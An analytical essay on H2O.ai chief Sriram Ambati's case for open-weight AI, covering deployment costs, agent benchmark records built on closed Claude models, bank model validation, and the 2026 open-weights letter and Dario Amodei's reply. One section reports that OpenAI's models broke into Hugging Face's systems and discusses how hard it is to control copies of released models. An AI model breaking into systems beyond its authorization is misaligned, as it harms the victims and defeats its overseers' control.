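Owning a model saves money only at high enough volume. In an invented example, an insurer pays a hosted service one cent to read each page of its claims. Running a model on its own hardware would cost a tenth of a cent per page, plus $200,000 a year for equipment and an engineer. The insurer would save 0.9 cents a page, so it would have to process about 22 million pages a year to break even. A large insurer might process that many, but a small town's council would do better to pay by the page.

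H2O.ai's own evidence supports the same conclusion but is limited. The company said it had cut a North American telecom operator's token costs tenfold by replacing a leading large model with a small fine-tuned one running on the operator's hardware. It didn't name the operator or give the cost of the hardware and staff. It also reported that its smaller Mississippi model scored 274 out of 300 on a text-recognition test, ahead of a model with more than 30 times as many parameters. That is impressive for a narrow task, though the larger model dates from 2024.

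The commodity argument applies to small models too. Anyone can download Mississippi for free, so the file can't earn H2O.ai much. Customers would pay for help adapting it to their documents and keeping it running, which H2O.ai sells.

Many people who use open models also rent them. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight. This supports Ambati's case, but OpenRouter's customers pay by the token to use the models on someone else's computers.

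### The models behind H2O.ai's records

H2O.ai's leading results on two tests of AI agents relied on closed models. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps. The first test, GAIA, has 466 questions that require skills such as searching the web, reading files and running code. In December 2024 H2O.ai's agent took first place with 65%, against about 92% for humans. McKinney (2024) wrote in *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard* that the agent's primary model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ambati openly acknowledged this in *H2O.ai sets the world record in GAIA Agentic AI benchmark with h2oGPTe*, and said that the previous record holders, at Google DeepMind, had used the same model.

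H2O.ai raised its score to 75% in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then to 79.7% by adding Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second test, *FutureX*, asks agents to predict real events before they happen. H2O.ai took first place in early 2026 with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The GAIA scores allow a rough comparison of how much H2O.ai's software and the model each contributed. H2O.ai's agent beat Google's by about 16 percentage points when both used the same Claude model, so the software clearly mattered. But H2O.ai's platform scored only about 45% with the open model DeepSeek R1, 30 points lower than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Today's open models would probably do much better than R1.

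When Ambati called closed AI a relic, his company's best agent depended on closed models. H2O.ai lets customers choose their models, and entering a contest with a weaker one would have been foolish. Still, its engineers could use any model, and they picked closed ones for the hardest work.

Ambati presented the 79.7% record as something governments, the customers he most wants to reach, could have on their own premises. But nobody can download Claude, so a ministry that runs everything on its own disconnected machines would have to replace it with an open model and would probably get a lower score.

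### What sovereign AI still depends on

Ambati says sovereign AI is possible only with open weights. He is right if sovereignty includes the power to inspect and change the model. The supplier of a closed model can install it in a customer's country, but the customer can't alter it or keep a copy when the contract ends.

But open weights are not enough on their own. Meinhardt and colleagues studied the sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that these often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on those companies. They counted 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of AI computing centres. Switching to another company's chips later would be costly, partly because a country would have to rewrite much of its code. Buyers also depend on the American government, whose export controls delayed Kazakhstan's purchase of its first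 supercomputer. Most smaller sellers of sovereign AI also build on foreign technology.

If a European ministry runs H2O.ai's platform with Kimi K3.1 Pro on Nvidia chips, Moonshot can't take the model back, which is a real gain. But the ministry still needs chips from Nvidia and a licence from H2O.ai, both American companies, and has no guarantee that Moonshot will publish its next model. An American agency that refuses to use Chinese models has to use Ergo instead, which by Raschka's measure increases the agency's lag from about three months to six.

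Meinhardt and colleagues nonetheless recommend open-source AI to widen countries' choices without losing access to the best systems. They want less from it than Ambati does. They advise managing dependence on suppliers and not treating sovereignty as a goal in itself, whereas H2O.ai tells customers that they should own their AI.

### How much his commercial interest matters

Ambati's company benefits when language models are cheap and interchangeable, so he has a reason to call large models a commodity whether or not they are.

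His opponents have commercial interests too. Axios points out that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. Nvidia supports open models and benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Anthropic, which Axios calls the clearest public sceptic of the most powerful open-weight models, sells closed ones. These interests aren't enough to refute either side's argument, since both sides have them and one side must be right about whether open models will overtake closed ones. Nor do they change evidence such as Raschka's figure of 93 days.

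Commercial interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't check. The telecom operator's tenfold saving, for example, deserves little weight until the operator or an auditor confirms it. Admissions that hurt the company's case deserve more trust. H2O.ai had nothing to gain from writing in 2023 that open models lagged behind closed ones, or from naming Claude in 2024 as the main model behind its record.

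## What he says about regulation and safety

Ambati has said much less about regulation than about open models. His comments come mainly from two conversations in late 2023, a panel in 2024 and a statement in August 2026. He does not propose a rule or name a law he opposes in any of them. H2O.ai has a more developed view of how banks should test their models, and much of it comes from Agus Sudjianto, a banker who later joined the company.

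### Two conversations with a banker

Ambati interviewed Sudjianto, then head of model risk at Wells Fargo, in San Francisco on November 7, 2023, at *H2O.ai's first Open Source GenAI World event*. In the company's transcript, *Fireside Chat*, Ambati begins by asking, "Should LLMs [large language models] be severely regulated?" He describes one camp in Silicon Valley that thinks these models are destroying everything, and another devoted to techno-optimism, "which we actually believe very strongly in". Techno-optimists expect faster technological progress to solve far more problems than it causes.

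Ambati let his guest, Sudjianto, answer. Speaking for himself, not Wells Fargo, Sudjianto said he wasn't in the doom camp and hoped for "sensible regulation" that wouldn't pick a winner. Sudjianto, who once designed car engines, cited the combustion engine as a technology that people had to live with for a century.

Ambati replied, "Regulatory capture, as they will say, right?" and moved on to how banks test models. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, for instance by backing a licence that only large firms can afford. The danger is real, but Ambati didn't say whether he meant it as a reason to write rules carefully or to have none. Neither man mentioned the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed eight days earlier.

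They went a little further in Singapore on December 1, at an event listed as *H2O Gen AI Day* (2023). H2O.ai's transcript, *Singapore Fireside Chat 2023*, has no speaker names, but the man who had been describing Wells Fargo was almost certainly Sudjianto. He said governments should regulate the applications of language models, not the models themselves, because "that's where the danger is". He feared that big corporations would pay lobbyists to get rules that favored them, and that open source would lose because it "doesn't have a lobbyist". That worry has held up poorly, since Nvidia, Microsoft and Google were all publicly defending open weights in Washington by July 2026.

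The reply, apparently from Ambati, was that "AI is math" and "needs to be in the hands of the people". But governments have regulated mathematical technology before, as when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software for much of the 1990s. The software spread anyway, and the government eventually dropped most of the controls. The precedent therefore gives more support to the argument that such rules don't work than to the argument that governments have no right to make them.

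The same speaker added that "if it's a good purpose it will get enough audience and enough momentum". This seems to be the closest Ambati has come to an argument about safety. It may well be true of good purposes, but a single person with a downloaded model can pursue a harmful one without an audience.

### A panel on regulation

In June 2024 Ambati joined a panel on AI governance and regulation at Collision, a conference in Toronto. The summary by Web Summit, the organizer, includes only his prediction about a million billionaires and his warning to companies that don't adopt AI, though he may have said more.

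The other two panellists did talk about oversight. Gemma Galdón-Clavell, who runs the auditing company Eticas.ai, said anyone who doesn't audit their systems "should not go to market", and called it irresponsible to put unaudited AI into medicine, hiring, security or education. She also warned that a company can inherit liability when it buys a model its supplier tested poorly. Dominique Shelton Leipzig, a privacy lawyer, said 100 countries had drafted frameworks for governing AI and urged companies to comply before the laws took effect.

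Ambati doesn't appear to have taken a public position on any particular law, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 1047, the most contested American AI bill of 2024. SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on developers of very large models. The law firm Fenwick, in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, puts the bill's threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Epoch AI estimates that even Kimi K2.5, released more than a year after the governor vetoed the bill, used only about a seventeenth of that. H2O.ai's own models are far smaller, so the bill would hardly have affected them. But opponents argued that it would discourage companies such as Meta from publishing weights. Since H2O.ai builds on weights that other companies publish, it is a little surprising that Ambati seems to have stayed out of the debate.

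### How a bank tests a model

Ambati does promote one kind of oversight, the banking practice of model risk management, in which people who didn't build a model test and monitor it. Sudjianto described how this worked at Wells Fargo, which used several thousand models. The bank employed one validator for every three people who built models. The validators answered to the chief risk officer, who reported to the board, and they had "absolute power" to keep a model out of use. Sudjianto advised the San Francisco audience to find out whom a company's head of responsible AI reports to. He said you can start to "smell the rotten piece" if that person reports to the business that builds and uses the models.

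His main example was customer complaints at Wells Fargo. The bank received 1.5 million a month and, by his account, had ten days to resolve each one or face a penalty. The staff who read and routed them were poorly paid and soon left, and they picked the right department a little over 60% of the time. A language model did so more than 80% of the time. On those figures, the model would cut misdirected complaints from roughly half a million a month to under 300,000, which would still leave many customers waiting on the wrong department.

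A validator therefore wants to know where the model fails as well as how often. Suppose it correctly routes only 55% of mortgage complaints, which make up a tenth of the total, and 88% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still almost 85%, so a bank that looked only at the average would miss the problem with mortgage complaints.

The validator then tests robustness, meaning whether small changes in the input distort the result. She replaces words with synonyms, which shouldn't change where a complaint goes, or inserts a "not", which sometimes should. For a credit model, she might raise an applicant's income and check that the score doesn't fall. She also checks how well the model performs when conditions change, as in a recession, and how uncertain its answers are. Monitoring continues after the bank starts using the model, because customers and their complaints change.

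Banks also want to explain a model's decisions. For credit models, Sudjianto said, Wells Fargo chose the data and kept the design simple enough to interpret. The bank didn't design the language models it got from outside, and "now we have to do damage control", he said. Validators can't be sure that their test questions are new to such a model, since the questions may have been in its training data. Wells Fargo therefore blocked ChatGPT and similar services for its staff and ruled out letting customers use a text-generating model directly, at least for the near future.

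H2O.ai later built a product around these ideas and hired Sudjianto. *H2O.ai Becomes First to Bring Model Risk Management to Generative AI* describes the software, which writes test questions on a range of topics, scores the answers automatically, and groups the failures so that staff can see what they have in common. It also uses human ratings to adjust its scores, since they may differ from a person's. Ambati promised banks "auditable, explainable, and reliable outcomes", but the company gave no figures for how many faults the tests find.

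So H2O.ai sells banks both a platform for building AI applications and the tools for testing them. This is less of a conflict than the one Sudjianto warned about, because the bank's own validators run the tests and can also use other tools, as careful validators probably would.

### American guidance after April 2026

For 15 years, American banks followed a guidance letter on model risk called SR 11-7, which Sudjianto cited in Singapore. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17, 2026, and two other bank regulators adopted the same guidance. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners won't criticize a bank for departing from it. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion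 in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", and said they planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

A credit-scoring model clearly falls within the new guidance. A language model that only sorts complaints may too, since it generates nothing, but a chatbot that answers customers does not. H2O.ai's announcement of its testing product cites the "strict regulatory guidelines" that banks face. That selling point is now weaker for generative AI in the United States. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance, so many will probably keep their validators anyway. Laws against discriminatory lending still apply.

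Even at its strictest, model risk management covers only the mistakes of an organization that wants to avoid them, such as a credit model that treats one group of applicants unfairly or a chatbot that invents a bank policy. It can't stop a stranger with no validator or chief risk officer from downloading an open-weight model, training away its safeguards and using it to write malicious software. Sudjianto's proposal to regulate applications has the same limit, because a regulator can inspect a bank's application but not one that a criminal never registers. The police can pursue the criminal afterwards if they can find him.

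### The letter of July 2026

The public dispute that H2O.ai joined in August 2026 centred on misuse by strangers. It began with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Twenty-five companies and organizations published an open letter four days later, on July 24, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

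The original signatories of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By August 3, Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 names.

H2O.ai is not among the letter's signatories, although its competitor DataRobot is. On August 11, H2O.ai announced in *H2O.ai Joins Open Secure AI Alliance* that it "backs the principles" of the letter. Microsoft has since stopped adding names, according to its *Contact us* page, so H2O.ai may have been too late to sign.

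The alliance that H2O.ai joined is a separate project, which Nvidia launched on July 27 to share open tools for securing software and AI agents. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* now lists more than 100 partners. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for example, contributes to a system that verifies an agent's identity, so that only authorized programs can reach a company's data. Hugging Face developed a file format that lets people load a model's weights without the risk of running hidden code. These tools are useful whether a model is open or closed, and Nvidia writes that the world needs both kinds, whereas Ambati had called closed AI a relic eighteen months earlier.

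In the August announcement Ambati said, "Open source is about freedom, not just free." Free-software campaigners have drawn this distinction since the 1980s, pointing out that a program can cost nothing even if its users aren't allowed to change it. He added that AI is "far too important to not be open" and that open models would bring abundance. He didn't mention misuse, although he was announcing that his company had joined a security alliance. The company's part of the announcement discusses security, but the controls it names, such as limits on what an agent may access, protect the organization that runs the agent.

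### A release that nobody can undo

The letter's signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly powerful models that they can inspect and run themselves. They also argue that more researchers looking at a model will find more of its flaws. They say closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and if everyone depends on a few of them, one failure affects everyone.

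Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worried about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or biological attack. Developers find it very hard to put safeguards on open weights or monitor their use, and once the weights are released, "they cannot be withdrawn".

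He also doubted that access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute even if things went well.

The letter's signatories rely on an analogy with open-source software, but the analogy works best for ordinary security bugs. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix, and users who don't install it mostly endanger themselves. Publishing a safer AI model doesn't change the copies of the earlier one that people already have. If the earlier model can help make weapons, people who want that help have every reason to keep it, and they endanger everyone else by doing so.

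This makes the signatories' request for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" hard to accept for the most capable models. The rule is sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but by the time anyone has demonstrated harm from open weights, the copies can't be recalled. The rule suits H2O.ai's small document-reading models much better, since the worst they could plausibly do is far less serious.

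Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would show whether a particular open model is dangerous, which he thinks nobody should assume in advance. He acknowledges a serious weakness in his proposal, which is that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they would endanger it too. Until China takes part, American tests would hold back American developers while anyone could still download an untested Chinese model.

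### What each side takes from the Hugging Face breach

Both sides could cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Supporters of open weights stress the investigation afterwards, which closed models refused to help with. According to Nvidia, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. The models that broke in were closed, which also supports the signatories' point that closed models aren't safe by default.

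Sceptics can draw a different lesson from the breach, which Axios presented as a real-world test of Amodei's argument that capable models become harder to control once their weights are public. OpenAI could shut down or retrain its own models, but if models with the same abilities had been available to download, nobody could have done that for every copy.

The breach is good evidence that defenders should have a capable model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most powerful models, because GLM 5.2 was good enough. Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by verifying their customers and letting genuine defenders through, though a company under attack may not have time to apply.

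### What Washington has done

American officials considered open weights before Ambati's allies wrote their letter. Biden's 2023 executive order singled out powerful open models with tens of billions of parameters. The federal study that followed in July 2024 advised the government to monitor such models but not restrict them yet.

The Trump administration was divided in the summer of 2026. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, publicly championed open weights, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In August, Duane O'Brien, who heads the Open Source Initiative, wrote in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026) that Washington was weighing trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at open models. He argued that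 such restrictions wouldn't make the models disappear and would only leave Americans less able to study and secure models everyone else was using. Chinese and American developers were still offering open weights in December 2026.

A ban on Chinese models would hurt H2O.ai's American customers, who would lose the best open models. Amodei opposes such a ban too. He points out that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so barring those businesses from using a model does little to prevent attacks. But he wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. The letter's signatories, however, defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to target only its unlawful uses.

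Ambati's allies and Amodei differ most clearly over compulsory testing. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation but don't say that anyone should require it. Amodei would require a check before a developer publishes a model, similar to the one Sudjianto described at Wells Fargo, where people other than the builders tested a model before the bank could use it. He also welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, which would probably include H2O-Danube and H2O-Mississippi. Ambati recommends independent testing to banks, but he hasn't said publicly whether the developers of the most powerful open models should have to accept it.
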